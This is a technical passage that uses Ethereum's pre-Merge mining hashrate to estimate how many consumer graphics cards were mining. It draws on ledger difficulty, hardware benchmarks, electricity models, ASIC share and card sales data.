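# Ethereum GPU mining before the 2022 Merge as a count of the world's consumer graphics computing power

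## How Ethereum mining worked and what its hashrate measured

Ethereum is a public blockchain, a ledger of payments and small programs copied on thousands of computers. From its launch on 30 July 2015 until 15 September 2022, it paid new units of its currency, ether, to anyone who ran a guessing computation known as mining. Most miners used graphics cards, the add-in boards people buy to play video games, which can also train and run AI models. No register records how many of these cards the world's hobbyists and small firms own. For Ethereum's mining years, the ledger is a partial substitute because it holds enough information to work out the combined speed of all the miners on any given day. How well that speed measures general computing power depends on what a card did when it mined.

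### Proof of work, rewards and pools

Ethereum is a shared ledger that adds transactions in batches called blocks. Under its original rule, proof of work, the next block was added by whichever computer first solved a puzzle that could only be solved by trial and error. A miner took a summary of the proposed block, attached an arbitrary number, and ran the two through a scrambling function that produced a 256-bit number. If the result was below a set threshold, the miner won; otherwise it tried another number. The hashrate is the number of these guesses per second. One good card made tens of millions (MH/s). The whole network made hundreds of trillions (TH/s), and for a time in 2022 more than a thousand trillion (PH/s).

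Etherscan, a website for looking up Ethereum's blocks, lists the winning miner's reward for *Block #15523267*, dated 12 September 2022, as 2 new ether plus 0.16 in fees, minus 0.14 that the protocol destroyed. The total was worth about $3,465 at that day's price.

The protocol controlled the pace of blocks through a number called the difficulty. The threshold is 2^256 divided by the difficulty, according to the documentation of an Ethash software library on docs.rs. Each guess therefore has a probability of one in the difficulty of winning, and the difficulty is also the average number of guesses needed to find a block. The difficulty rose when miners joined and blocks came too fast, and fell when miners left. *An Analysis of the First 100000 Blocks* (Simonsson, 2015) reports that the second block took 29 seconds, but that block times dropped to 1 second, the shortest the rules allowed, as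 larger miners arrived and before the difficulty had caught up. In later years the interval usually stayed between 12 and 14 seconds, according to Fortune (2022).

By September 2022 the difficulty stood near 12 quadrillion (1.2 × 10^16). A fast card making 93 million guesses a second would have needed about four years, on average, to find one block. Miners therefore joined pools, which combined their guesses and shared the rewards in proportion to the work, so that each miner earned a small, steady income.

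Mining ended with the Merge, Ethereum's switch to proof of stake, which gives the right to add blocks to people who have deposited ether and requires no guessing. The mining pool F2Pool mined the last block before the switch, number 15,537,393, according to CoinDesk's *Crypto Miner F2Pool Mined the Last-Ever PoW Ether Block Before Merge* (2022).

### What one guess cost

Ethereum's puzzle used its own scrambling function, Ethash. The ethereum.org page on its forerunner, *Dagger-Hashimoto*, lists two aims: to give ASICs (chips built to run only one algorithm) as little advantage as possible, and to let an ordinary computer check a winning guess with little computation. The designers pursued both aims by making each guess depend on a large mining dataset, which miners called the DAG.

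The official specification, the Ethereum Foundation's *ethereum.ethash*, sets out how the file comes about. Every 30,000 blocks, a period of a little under five days, the protocol derives a new seed. From the seed, software computes a small cache, which began at 16 MiB (a MiB is 2^20 bytes) and had reached about 81 MiB by the Merge. From the cache, software computes the mining dataset, mixing 256 cache entries into each 64-byte item. One guess then runs as follows:

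1. The card scrambles the block summary and the trial number into a 64-byte value, and writes it out twice to form a 128-byte "mix".
2. It uses the current mix to calculate a position in the mining dataset, reads the 128 bytes stored there, and blends them into the mix.
3. It repeats step 2 until it has made 64 reads.
4. It compresses the mix, scrambles it once more together with the value from step 1, and compares the result with the threshold.

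The reads account for nearly all of the work in each guess. Each read's position depends on the data from the previous one, so the card cannot reorder the reads. The dataset is also far too big for the chip's fast memory, so every guess has to move 64 × 128 = 8,192 bytes out of the card's main memory. A miner could keep only the cache and recompute dataset items as needed, but each guess would then require about 2 MiB of cache reads, 256 times as much. That is practical for checking one winning guess, but not for making millions of guesses a second.

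A card's top speed therefore follows from its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read its own memory:

hashrate = memory bandwidth ÷ 8,192 bytes

Nvidia's GeForce RTX 3080, a high-end gaming card of 2020, has a rated memory bandwidth of 760 GB/s. Dividing that by the 8,192 bytes read for each hash gives a ceiling of 92.8 MH/s. Tom's Hardware's *How to Optimize Your GPU for Ethereum Mining (Updated)* (2021) measured 85 MH/s with factory settings and 93 to 94 MH/s after tuning. It found that cards of this generation run their memory slightly below the rated speed when mining, which lowers the ceiling with factory settings to about 90 MH/s. Tuning pushed the memory above the rated speed and raised the ceiling to about 98 MH/s. In both cases, the card reached roughly 95% of the ceiling.

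Other models fit less well. The table compares the calculated ceiling for eight cards, at their rated bandwidth, with the tuned speeds that Tom's Hardware (2021) published in a separate ranking of mining cards.

| Card | Rated bandwidth (GB/s) | Calculated ceiling (MH/s) | Measured, tuned (MH/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 936 | 114 | 106.5 |
| RTX 3080 | 760 | 93 | 93.9 |
| RTX 3070 | 448 | 55 | 61.3 |
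| RTX 3060 Ti | 448 | 55 | 60.6 |
| Radeon RX 6800 | 512 | 63 | 64.5 |
| RTX 2080 Super | 496 | 61 | 43.9 |
| GTX 1080 Ti | 484 | 59 | 44 |
| Radeon VII | 1,024 | 125 | 83.6 |

The speeds above the ceiling come from overclocked memory. The RTX 3070 mined with its memory running at 16 gigabits per second per pin instead of the rated 14, which raises the formula's result to 62.5 MH/s. The last three cards in the table fell short of the ceiling by a quarter to a third. For the RTX 2080 Super, Tom's Hardware suspected slower memory timings, meaning longer waits before each read, which matter a great deal when the reads are scattered. The formula is therefore nearly exact for the newer cards but overestimates the speed of some older ones.

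### Reading the hashrate from the ledger

Nobody could observe all the miners at once, so the network's hashrate could not be measured directly (McDonald, 2022, *Ethereum Emissions*). It was estimated from the difficulty, D, which is the average number of guesses needed to find a block. If blocks arrive every T seconds on average, the miners are making D ÷ T guesses per second.

Etherscan's *Block #15489221* lists a difficulty of 12,110,733,009,331,773 for a block that the pool Ethermine mined on the morning of 7 September 2022. Blocks that day came 13.85 seconds apart on average. Dividing the difficulty by that interval gives a network hashrate of 874 TH/s. The calculation has to use the average interval because the time to any one block is largely luck. This block took 28 seconds, and dividing by 28 would have given 432 TH/s, about half the true figure.

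Averaging over more blocks gives a steadier estimate. Every block page also lists the total difficulty, the sum of the difficulties of all blocks so far, which estimates the number of guesses ever made. Etherscan's *Block #15487534* and Etherscan's *Block #15492222* are 4,688 blocks and 64,950 seconds apart on that same 7 September. The total difficulty rose by 5.76 × 10^19 between them, which works out to 887 TH/s. Chance alone puts an error of about 1.5% on an average over that many blocks (one divided by the square root of their number), so 874 and 887 TH/s agree.

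Published hashrate figures differed by more than chance would explain, largely because sources used different values of T, the block time. In *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge*, Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues (2023) explain that popular statistics sites divide the difficulty by the expected block time, whereas they divide it by the actual time. Coin Metrics (*Hash Rate*) also uses the actual time. For the block worked through above, an assumed 13 seconds instead of the actual 13.85 gives 932 TH/s. Two days before that block, The Block's *Ethereum Classic hits all-time high hash rate ahead of The Merge* (2022) reported "over 930 TH/s", a figure very likely based on the same assumption.

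Gaps of this size were normal. CoinDesk's *Ethereum Hashrate Reaches All-Time High* (2021) quotes two figures for 19 May 2021, 632.8 TH/s from Etherscan and 604.5 TH/s from another site, OKLink, a difference of 5%. McDonald found that figures from a third site, CoinWarz, were 4–5% below Etherscan's before 2018 and 5–8% above them after mid-2019.

A smaller error remains whatever the choice of T. Sometimes two miners found valid blocks at nearly the same moment. Only one block could join the chain, and the other became an "uncle", which Etherscan's *Exploring the Uncle Block Page* describes as left out of the chain but still rewarded. The total difficulty omits the work behind uncles, so hashrates derived from it are slightly low.

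### The peak and the last days

Etherscan's *Ethereum Network Hash Rate Chart* shows the daily average rising nearly a hundred-thousandfold, from a low of 11.5 billion guesses per second on launch day in 2015 to a high of 1,127 TH/s on 13 May 2022. The ledger gives a somewhat lower peak of 1,080 TH/s, based on the difference in total difficulty between two blocks from that day, Etherscan's *Block #14765513* and *Block #14770272*. Kiffer and colleagues put the hashrate of early September at 18.6% below its record, which implies a record of about 1,074 TH/s. Uncles may explain why Etherscan's figure is 4% higher than the ledger's, since one uncle for every 25 blocks or so would be enough. These figures agree closely enough to put the peak at about 1.1 PH/s, but not to justify a third significant digit.

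Estimates for June 2022 need more care because of Ethereum's "difficulty bomb", a programmed rise in difficulty meant to slow mining steadily and so force the move to proof of stake. Developers postponed it on 30 June (Fortune, 2022). While the bomb was active, difficulty rose and blocks slowed down without any new cards joining, so a site that kept dividing difficulty by 13 seconds would have shown growth that had not happened.

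The same subtraction works for the final days, using Etherscan's *Block #15536215*, from 12 September, and *Block #15537393*, the last mined block.

| Stretch of the ledger (2022, UTC) | Blocks | Average block time | Hashrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May, 05:31 to 23:16 | 4,759 | 13.4 s | 1,080 TH/s |
| 7 September, 01:43 to 19:46 | 4,688 | 13.9 s | 887 TH/s |
| 12 September, 21:52, to 15 September, 01:50 | 12,948 | 14.4 s | 845 TH/s |
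| 15 September, 01:50 to 06:42 | 1,178 | 14.9 s | 749 TH/s |

The drop in the last five hours is far too large to be chance, so some miners had switched off or moved on before the end. Blockworks' *Ether Price Flat After Merge as Miners Hunt for Hashrate Home* gives more than 1,000 TH/s for the last full day of mining. That is inconsistent with the ledger, since even the 13-second shortcut yields only about 940 TH/s. For the fleet just before the Merge, meaning all the cards then mining Ethereum, the sensible figure to use is 874 TH/s, from early September, which is a fifth below the peak.

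### Bandwidth, and only indirectly cards or FLOP/s

Since every guess moves 8,192 bytes, the hashrate can be converted into memory traffic. At 874 TH/s, the fleet was reading about 7.2 exabytes (7.2 × 10^18 bytes) per second from its own memory, and at the peak it was reading close to 9. ASICs accounted for a small part of this. The total rated bandwidth of the hardware was probably somewhat higher, because older cards could not use all of theirs. From May 2021, Nvidia also shipped versions of the RTX 3080 and other cards that deliberately limited Ethash speed (Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 3080* page calls them "lite hash rate"). Tom's Hardware found that these mined at about half the normal speed until miners' software recovered part of the loss.

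The network's hashrate does not convert directly into a number of cards, because 874 TH/s could come from RTX 3080s or from three times as many older Radeon RX 580s, which each produced 29 MH/s.

Hashrate also has no fixed conversion to floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), the usual measure of computing capacity for AI. AMD's Radeon RX 6800, 6800 XT and 6900 XT have the same memory but 60, 72 and 80 compute units, the blocks of circuitry that do the arithmetic. All three mined at about 64.5 MH/s, so the largest card's extra third of arithmetic hardware did not raise its hashrate. Miners even lowered their cards' processor speeds. Tom's Hardware ran the RTX 3070's processor at 960 MHz, about half its normal clock, and found that raising it to 1.9 GHz increased power use but not the hashrate.

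### The memory floor

Memory also limited which cards could mine, because a card had to hold the whole mining dataset to run at full speed. By the specification, the dataset began at 1 GiB and grew by 8 MiB every 30,000 blocks. It passed 4 GiB at block 11,520,000, around the end of 2020, and had reached 5,160 MiB, or 5.04 GiB, when the last block was mined. Cards with 4 GB, including large numbers of older Radeon RX 570s, had dropped out well before the Merge, and Tom's Hardware noted that the new Radeon RX 6500 XT could not mine Ethereum either. At the usual pace of blocks, the dataset would still have fit on 6 GB cards for more than a year and a half after mining stopped.

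The 2022 hashrate therefore measured, with very few exceptions, only cards with 6 GB of memory or more, and left out the smaller cards in the world's gaming computers. Memory beyond that minimum did not make a card mine faster. The 12 GB RTX 3060, which has a narrower memory bus, mined at 48.6 MH/s, while the 8 GB RTX 3060 Ti mined at 60.6 MH/s.

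## From hashrate to a number of graphics cards

Dividing the hashrate by the speed of the average card gives the number of cards. The hashrate can be calculated from blockchain data to within a few percent, but the average card's speed cannot, because a block shows which pool found it and not what hardware was used. Estimates of the number of cards therefore differ mainly in what they assume about the average card.

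One way to avoid the assumption is to pick a single model and state the whole network in it. The result is a number of card-equivalents. At the 874 TH/s of early September 2022, and at tuned speeds, Ethereum's miners had the combined speed of:

- 8.2 million RTX 3090s,
- 9.3 million RTX 3080s,
- 14.3 million RTX 3070s, or
- 30 million Radeon RX 580s.

All four figures describe the same network, and none of them counts real cards, though this is easy to forget once a figure circulates. DSHR's Blog's *The Power of Ethereum's Merge* (2022) quotes a weekly tally, taken a month after the switch, in which about 232,000 "RTX 3070 equivalents" had shut down in seven days. The tally put the week's fall at 1.59% of Ethereum's former mining, so the whole network was equivalent to about 14.6 million RTX 3070s, close to the figure in the list. If the cards that stopped that week were old RX 580s, the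 real number was about half a million, not 232,000.

### Where the figure of 20 million comes from

*Ethereum's Merge Completed Without a Hitch, GPUs Are Free* (Tom's Hardware, 2022), published on the day of the Merge, gives the best-known count of real cards. It converts a network hashrate of around 900 TH/s to roughly 9.5 million RTX 3080s, which works out to 94.7 MH/s per card. It estimates that the true number was probably "closer to 20 million GPUs", because many slower and older cards had also been mining.

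Anyone can check the division in the first step. The second step is a guess by a writer who knew the hardware well but cited no data on which models miners owned. Raising the estimate from 9.5 to 20 million cards requires lowering the assumed average speed to 45 MH/s, about what a tuned RTX 2080 Super or GTX 1080 Ti could do.

Two days later, Gregable's *GPU Prices leading up to the Ethereum Merge* (2022), a blog post about eBay prices, repeated the figure without its qualification. It states that "roughly 20 million GPUs" had been mining until the switch, and gives no source. The number therefore still rests on one informed guess about average speed. That guess can be tested against records of which cards miners used and estimates of how much electricity they drew. The inputs to both tests come from published sources, but the card counts below are new calculations that do not appear in those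 sources.

### Testing it against the mix of cards

The table shows how far the count moves with the average speed.

| Average speed per card (MH/s) | Cards at 874 TH/s, early September 2022 (millions) | Cards at 1,100 TH/s, the May 2022 peak (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 29.1 | 36.7 |
| 35 | 25.0 | 31.4 |
| 40 | 21.9 | 27.5 |
| 45 | 19.4 | 24.4 |
| 50 | 17.5 | 22.0 |
| 55 | 15.9 | 20.0 |
| 60 | 14.6 | 18.3 |

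A single card could run at either the lowest or the highest speed in the table. In Kryptex's *Overclocking Database*, miners reported 29 MH/s for an RX 580, about 33 for a GTX 1660 Super or GTX 1070 Ti, 56 for a Radeon RX 5700 XT and 63 for an RTX 3070. Nvidia advertised four mining-only cards at 26, 36, 45 and 86 MH/s. An average of 30 would require almost all cards to be old or cheap, and an average of 60 would require most miners to have replaced their cards since late 2020.

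The best evidence on which cards miners owned comes from HiveOS, an operating system for mining computers whose maker published statistics on the cards it was running. When McDonald read them in mid-November 2021, Nvidia made 55% of the cards and AMD the rest. The RTX 3070, at 61 MH/s, accounted for 17% of the Nvidia cards, or about 9% of all cards. The 8 GB RX 580, at 29 MH/s, accounted for 33% of the AMD cards, or about 15% of all cards.

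The speeds of the other three-quarters of the cards have to be assumed. If the remaining Nvidia cards averaged between 35 and 55 MH/s, and the remaining AMD cards between 30 and 45, the whole mix averaged between 35 and 49 MH/s. The midpoint is 42, so the guess of 45 MH/s is in the faster half of the range. At 874 TH/s, the range gives 18 to 25 million cards.

Three things could make the HiveOS mix unrepresentative of September 2022. First, the mix was ten months old by then, and the fleet was getting newer. In an earlier version of the same statistics, described by the mining pool 2Miners, AMD was narrowly ahead of Nvidia, and the 8 GB RX 580 and 4 GB RX 570 made up almost half of the AMD cards. The 4 GB cards had dropped out well before the Merge. Second, McDonald suspected that the largest and best-equipped farms did not use HiveOS, in which case its statistics overrepresent older hardware.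 Both of these would mean that the average card was faster than the mix implies, and that there were fewer cards. Third, it is unclear how much of the fleet the statistics cover. Hiveon, the company behind HiveOS, advertised 2 million active devices. That could be a tenth of the fleet, but a "device" might be a card or a whole computer, and the company also served miners who used ASICs.

McDonald's other sample came from Nanopool, a mid-sized pool that listed its workers publicly. Most workers had arbitrary names, but some miners named a machine after its cards, using labels that contained "3060Ti" or "1080". On each of five days in October and November 2021, McDonald collected about 200,000 names, of which around 69,000 belonged to active workers, and searched them for 28 common hardware terms. On average, McDonald could match 5,992 active workers a day to a card model. These workers used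 a wide range of old and new cards, so the latest generation can't have done nearly all the mining.

The Nanopool sample cannot directly give an average card speed, because a worker may hold one card or a dozen and the names seldom show how many. McDonald also reports the mix of cards by hashrate, which understates the number of slow cards. If half of a pool's hashrate came from 30 MH/s cards and half from 60 MH/s cards, two-thirds of its cards would be slow ones, and the average would be 40 MH/s, not 45. The sample was also small, as the matched workers produced 2.39 TH/s, a few tenths of one percent of the network. It is mainly useful for the second test, because McDonald also worked out how efficiently those machines used electricity.

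### McDonald's estimate of electricity use

McDonald set out to measure Ethereum's carbon emissions, and needed its power consumption first. Earlier researchers had mostly worked "top-down", from miners' income to what they could have spent on electricity. McDonald worked "bottom-up", from the hashrate and the measured performance of hardware:

power = (hashrate × hardware overhead × site overhead × grid loss) ÷ (hashing efficiency × power-supply efficiency)

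Hashing efficiency is the number of guesses a card makes per second for each watt it draws. Apart from the hashrate, the other terms in the equation account for electricity that never reaches a card. Hardware overhead covers the rest of the computer, site overhead covers cooling and lighting, and grid loss covers transmission. Power-supply efficiency is the share of electricity from the wall socket that remains after conversion to the form the card uses.

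| Parameter | Lowest power | Best estimate | Highest power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware overhead | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| Site overhead | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.20 |
| Grid loss | 1.05 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| Power-supply efficiency | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The hardware overhead is small because miners put several cards in one machine. McDonald's standard case has six cards that draw 121 W each at the socket, or 726 W in total, plus 20 W for all other parts, so the overhead is 746 ÷ 726 = 1.03. A hobbyist with a single low-power card in an ordinary desktop computer would have an overhead of 2.28, but such miners supplied very little of the hashrate.

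Most of the uncertainty comes from hashing efficiency. McDonald gathered more than 500 published benchmarks and 18 medians drawn from over 9,000 user-submitted results on the site MinerMonitoring, then fitted a trend through them by date. Typical efficiency rose from 0.17 MH/s per watt at Ethereum's launch to 0.48 at the Merge, with other hardware about 0.08 above or below the trend. For the peak day, 13 May 2022, the equation gives 3.3 GW, with 2.3 and 4.6 GW for the low and high parameters.

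A trend through benchmarks describes the hardware that people reviewed, which may be newer than the hardware they ran. McDonald made three checks against machines in use:

- The identifiable Nanopool workers, weighted by hashrate, averaged 0.38 MH/s per watt.
- The HiveOS mix came to 0.337 in November 2021, up from 0.232 in April 2020.
- Hut 8, a mining company, had bought $30 million of cards with a combined 1,600 GH/s, and the power figure for the purchase implied 0.4, measured at the socket.

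The third check contains a misprint. McDonald's paper gives Hut 8's power as 4 GW, more than the entire network used on its busiest day. Dividing 1,600 GH/s by 4 GW gives 0.0004 MH/s per watt, a thousandth of the ratio printed in the paper's next sentence. The power must be 4 MW, and the check holds with that correction.

HiveOS and Nanopool were both less efficient than the trend, and HiveOS was below even McDonald's low estimate. The HiveOS figure predates the Merge, which could explain part of the difference. If it had kept rising at the pace of the previous 19 months, it would have reached about 0.39 by the Merge, still well short of 0.48.

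### From gigawatts to cards

To turn power into cards, the overheads have to come off again. At the peak:

1. Dividing 3.3 GW by the three overheads (1.03 × 1.10 × 1.06 = 1.20) leaves 2.75 GW at the sockets of the cards' power supplies.
2. Multiplying by the power-supply efficiency of 0.90 leaves 2.47 GW drawn by the cards themselves.
3. The median card in the MinerMonitoring benchmarks drew 109 W while mining. Dividing 2.47 GW by 109 W gives 22.7 million cards.

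The same steps with McDonald's low and high parameters give 19 and 25 million cards. This range is proportionally much narrower than the original 2.3 to 4.6 GW because most of that spread came from overheads, which don't affect the card count. McDonald's online tracker showed 2.44 GW just before the Merge, and the count for that date falls to 16.8 million.

These results look like independent support for the figure of 20 million, but they are less independent than they seem. With the overheads gone, McDonald's power figure is simply the hashrate divided by the hashing efficiency. The whole calculation reduces to:

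number of cards = hashrate ÷ (hashing efficiency × watts per card)

The term in brackets is a speed per card. Just before the Merge it was 0.48 × 109, or 52 MH/s. The electricity method therefore assumes an average speed, like the first test, but it is useful because it calculates that speed from different data.

*How Much ETH Hashrate Can Ethereum Classic and Other Coins Absorb?* (Harper and Vera, 2022) uses a weighted average of 2.55 joules per million guesses, or 0.39 MH/s per watt, based on business records from Luxor, a mining-services firm that ran an Ethereum pool. At 874 TH/s, the same formula gives 2.23 GW. McDonald's tracker gives 2.09 GW after removing site overhead and grid loss. The two estimates differ by only 7%, even though McDonald's efficiency average came from benchmarks rather than commercial records.

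| Source of the efficiency figure | MH/s per watt | Speed of a 109 W card (MH/s) | Cards at 874 TH/s (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDonald's trend, September 2022 | 0.48 | 52 | 16.7 |
| Harper and Vera, September 2022 | 0.39 | 43 | 20.4 |
| Nanopool, late 2021 | 0.38 | 41 | 21.1 |
| HiveOS, November 2021 | 0.337 | 37 | 23.8 |

Luxor's figure may refer to electricity at the socket, which is what miners pay for. If so, the cards themselves drew less, and the second row becomes 17.9 million.

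The weakest number in these rows is the 109 W, which is the median of a set of benchmarks. The calculation should use the mean of the fleet, which is probably higher because the distribution has a long upper tail. McDonald's examples run from 70 W for a GTX 1660 Ti to 280 W for an RTX 3090. If the true mean was 130 W, the count drops from 22.7 to 19 million at the peak and from 16.8 to 14 million just before the Merge.

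McDonald tested the figure of 109 W per card by multiplying it by six and comparing the result, 654 W, with the median power of an identifiable Nanopool worker, 647 W. The match is close, but it depends on the median worker having six cards, which nobody observed. McDonald inferred the six cards from a broad cluster of workers at around 550 MH/s. To reach that rate with six cards, each would have to run at 92 MH/s, which is the speed of an RTX 3080 and about twice what the 109 W figure implies. Either those workers had more than six cards or their cards were unusually fast.

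### Why other energy estimates came out higher or lower

Published estimates of Ethereum's power draw just before the Merge ranged from 0.4 to more than 9 GW, but most of them are upper or lower limits. The number of cards is therefore less uncertain than this twentyfold range suggests.

Sedlmeir, Buhl and colleagues (2021) explain in *Recent Developments in Blockchain Technology and their Impact on Energy Consumption* how researchers set lower and upper limits on mining's energy use. The lower limit multiplies the hashrate by the energy per guess of the most efficient machine on sale. The upper limit divides miners' income by the price of electricity, without using the hashrate, on the reasoning that few people will pay more for power than they earn with it.

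De Vries (2022), in *Cryptocurrencies on the road to sustainability*, calculated lower and upper limits for Ethereum's power use. If the network's 871 TH/s had all come from the Jasminer X4, an ASIC that makes 2,500 MH/s on 1,200 W, the network would have drawn 418 MW. For the upper limit, miners were earning about 13,000 ether a day, worth $22.1 million, which would buy 9.21 GW at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The Ethereum Energy Consumption Index, which De Vries runs on the website Digiconomist, stood at 8.88 GW, just under the upper limit.

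The index cannot describe the actual fleet. Subtracting McDonald's overheads from 8.88 GW would leave enough power for 61 million cards at 109 W each, but each card would have to mine at 14 MH/s, half the speed of an RX 580. If there were fewer cards and each drew far more power, their efficiency would have been about 0.13 MH/s per watt, worse than typical hardware at Ethereum's launch in 2015. Most cards that inefficient had become unable to mine years earlier, when the dataset outgrew their memory.

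The income method goes wrong when mining is very profitable. Sedlmeir and colleagues argue that, in the long run, high profits attract more hardware until costs catch up with income. Between 2020 and 2022, a chip shortage hindered that process (Harper, 2022, *How Will the Ethereum Merge to Proof-of-Stake Impact the GPU Market?*), and miners also knew that Ethereum planned to stop paying them. At 2.44 GW and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would have cost about $5.9 million a day, roughly a quarter of income. The gap between the two methods changed with profitability. In McDonald's comparison, De Vries's figure was about 2.1 times the bottom-up one for 2018, 1.4 times in March 2020, when mining paid poorly, and 3.6 times by the Merge.

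*Blockchain sustainability beyond Bitcoin*, a Cambridge article by Neumueller, reports 2.44 GW for 14 September 2022. That is 21.41 TWh annualized, nearly the same as the 21.42 TWh it lists for McDonald. It also lists 21.99 TWh for the Crypto Carbon Ratings Institute and 77.77 TWh for Digiconomist. A later Cambridge article by the same researcher adds that, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs never exceeded mining income from 2015 to 2022, which fits the explanation for Digiconomist's high figure.

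The agreement between Cambridge and McDonald is weaker evidence than it looks, because Cambridge took its corrections for power supplies and other components from McDonald, and both averaged over existing models without knowing how many of each were running. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance listed almost 100 mining devices, kept those that could cover their electricity costs at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and gave every remaining model equal weight. Its researchers acknowledge that equal weights are unrealistic, since manufacturers made far more of some models than others.

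Even an exact power figure would not determine the number of cards, because large and small cards of similar efficiency use about the same total power for the same hashrate. De Vries also calculated the power use if every miner had an RTX 3090 Ti, at 132 MH/s and 346 W, and printed a result of 2.23 GW (the stated inputs give 2.28). That is close to McDonald's total for the same week, but it corresponds to only 6.6 million RTX 3090 Tis, while McDonald's figure implies 16.8 million ordinary cards.

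### How much of the hashrate came from ASICs

Some of the hashrate came from ASICs, but the calculations so far have attributed all of it to graphics cards, so the ASICs' share has to be deducted. If ASICs made a tenth of the guesses, the estimated number of cards falls by a tenth, however few ASICs there were.

In April 2021 the most common Ethereum ASIC was the Innosilicon A10 Pro, at 500 to 750 MH/s, according to The Block's *Bitmain is set to launch new Ethereum ASIC miner* (2021). Much faster machines came out only late in the period before the Merge. WhatToMine, a site for comparing mining profits, lists their release dates and performance. The last column below shows how many units of each model would have supplied 10% of the hashrate in early September 2022.

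| Machine | Released | Speed (MH/s) | Power (W) | Units for 10% of 874 TH/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innosilicon A11 Pro | November 2021 | 1,500 | 2,350 | 58,000 |
| Jasminer X4 | November 2021 | 2,500 | 1,200 | 35,000 |
| iPollo V1 | June 2022 | 3,600 | 3,100 | 24,000 |
| Bitmain Antminer E9 | July 2022 | 2,400 | 1,920 | 36,000 |

The E9 attracted the most attention because it came from Bitmain, the largest maker of Bitcoin-mining machines. The performance Bitmain advertised when it announced the E9 in April 2021 worked out to roughly 3,040 MH/s, according to The Block's *Bitmain hints at hash rate specification of upcoming Ethereum ASIC miner* (2021). When the machine went on sale, its rating was a fifth lower and Ethereum mining had about two months left. Anyone who bought one in the summer of 2022 was counting on another delay to the Merge or on the smaller coins that used the same algorithm.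 DSHR's Blog thought that only "a few" miners had one.

No manufacturer has published sales of these machines. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance looked for a study of ASIC makers' market shares on Ethereum, found none, and used one for Bitcoin instead. De Vries calls the graphics cards' share of the network large but unknown. Three pieces of indirect evidence put some limits on that share.

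One estimate of the ASIC share comes from Nanopool. McDonald identified over 500 machines made by Linzhi, a Chinese manufacturer that advertised its Phoenix model at 2,600 MH/s. He also found one miner with more than 300 Innosilicon A10s, which ran at a median of 374 MH/s instead of the advertised 500. Together these machines would have produced about 1.4 TH/s. The matched workers averaged 400 MH/s, and if the pool's other active workers averaged the same, Nanopool as a whole had about 28 TH/s, of which the identified ASICs made up 5%. Unlabelled ASICs would raise that share, and these figures predate the faster machines.

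Another estimate comes from Luxor's valuations. Harper and Vera valued all the hardware mining Ethereum at $8 billion in early September 2022. After the Merge, Harper valued the graphics cards alone at $7.19 billion. The difference suggests that other machines made up 10% of the value, but $8 billion is a round figure, so anything from 4% to 15% would fit. The share of value is also only a rough guide to the share of hashrate.

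The third is an upper limit on the ASIC share, based on where the hashrate went after the Merge. Owners of these ASICs then had little choice but to mine Ethereum Classic or EthereumPoW, two smaller coins with closely related algorithms. De Vries found that a month later the two together had about 174 TH/s, a fifth of Ethereum's former hashrate. In Neumueller's data, 49 TH/s of that was already on Ethereum Classic before the Merge. The remaining 125 TH/s is 14% of what Ethereum had lost, and DSHR's Blog quotes a tally with a similar figure, 15.7%, for coins of this family. Graphics cards supplied some of this hashrate, so the ASIC share should be lower still. The limit would be too low if many ASICs had already shut down by then, but the newer ones should have been among the last to stop because they used less energy per guess. The A11 Pro used 1.57 joules per million guesses and the Jasminer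 X4 less than 0.5, while Luxor's average for all hardware was 2.55.

An ASIC share of 5 to 15% fits all three, and 10% is a reasonable middle value. At 10%, graphics cards produced about 787 of the 874 TH/s.

### A range for the number of cards

The average speed of a card in September 2022 was probably between 40 and 55 MH/s. The HiveOS mix, which averages about 42, was ten months old by then and likely missed the best-equipped farms, so the true average should not be much lower than 40. McDonald's trend gives 52, and a mean power somewhat above 109 W would raise that to 55. These speeds, combined with the uncertainty over ASICs, give the following card counts for just before the Merge.

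| ASIC share of hashrate | 40 MH/s per card | 47 MH/s per card | 55 MH/s per card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20.8 million | 17.7 million | 15.1 million |
| 10% | 19.7 million | 16.7 million | 14.3 million |
| 15% | 18.6 million | 15.8 million | 13.5 million |

A defensible range for the fleet just before the Merge is therefore 14 to 21 million graphics cards, with a central estimate of about 17 million. For the peak in May, assuming 1,100 TH/s, the same method gives 17 to 26 million, with a central estimate of about 21 million. The fleet may have shrunk by more than these estimates imply, because miners with old, inefficient cards have the most reason to stop when the price of ether falls. Tom's Hardware's figure of 20 million thus fits the peak well but is somewhat high for the day the article appeared.

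The average speed per card is the largest source of error. Raising it from 40 to 55 MH/s lowers the count by more than a quarter, while raising the ASIC share from 5 to 15% lowers it by about a tenth. The ledger's hashrate is accurate to within a few percent. The available samples of real machines are not random, because they come from miners who used a particular operating system, labelled their computers or did business with Luxor. Large private farms are the hardest to observe. If they ran mainly RTX 3070s and 3080s and held most of the hashrate, the true number of cards would be near the bottom of the range or slightly below it.

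## What purchases and prices say about the fleet

The counts so far divide the network's hashrate by an assumed speed per card. Sales data offer another way to estimate the number of cards, because miners had to buy them and market researchers tracked how many cards manufacturers shipped and at what price. Shipment totals do not separate miners from gamers, so every estimate of miners' purchases depends on an assumption about who the buyers were.

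### Cards sold without a PC

Jon Peddie Research, an American market-research firm, infers mining purchases from the "attach rate", the number of graphics cards sold per 100 PCs. *Crypto-mining's half a billion dollar impact on AIB sales*, by the firm's founder, Peddie, explains the reasoning (an "AIB", or add-in board, is a graphics card). Ordinary buyers' card purchases roughly follow PC sales, but miners buy many cards and few PCs. A mining boom therefore pushes the attach rate above its usual trend, and the firm attributes the excess to miners.

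The rate had gradually fallen from 100% in the 1980s to about 34% in 2014. It reached 70% during the mining boom of 2016–18, later fell to 25%, and had risen to 50% by early 2021. Peddie concluded that miners and speculators bought about 25% of the cards shipped in the first quarter of 2021, or 700,000 cards worth $500 million.

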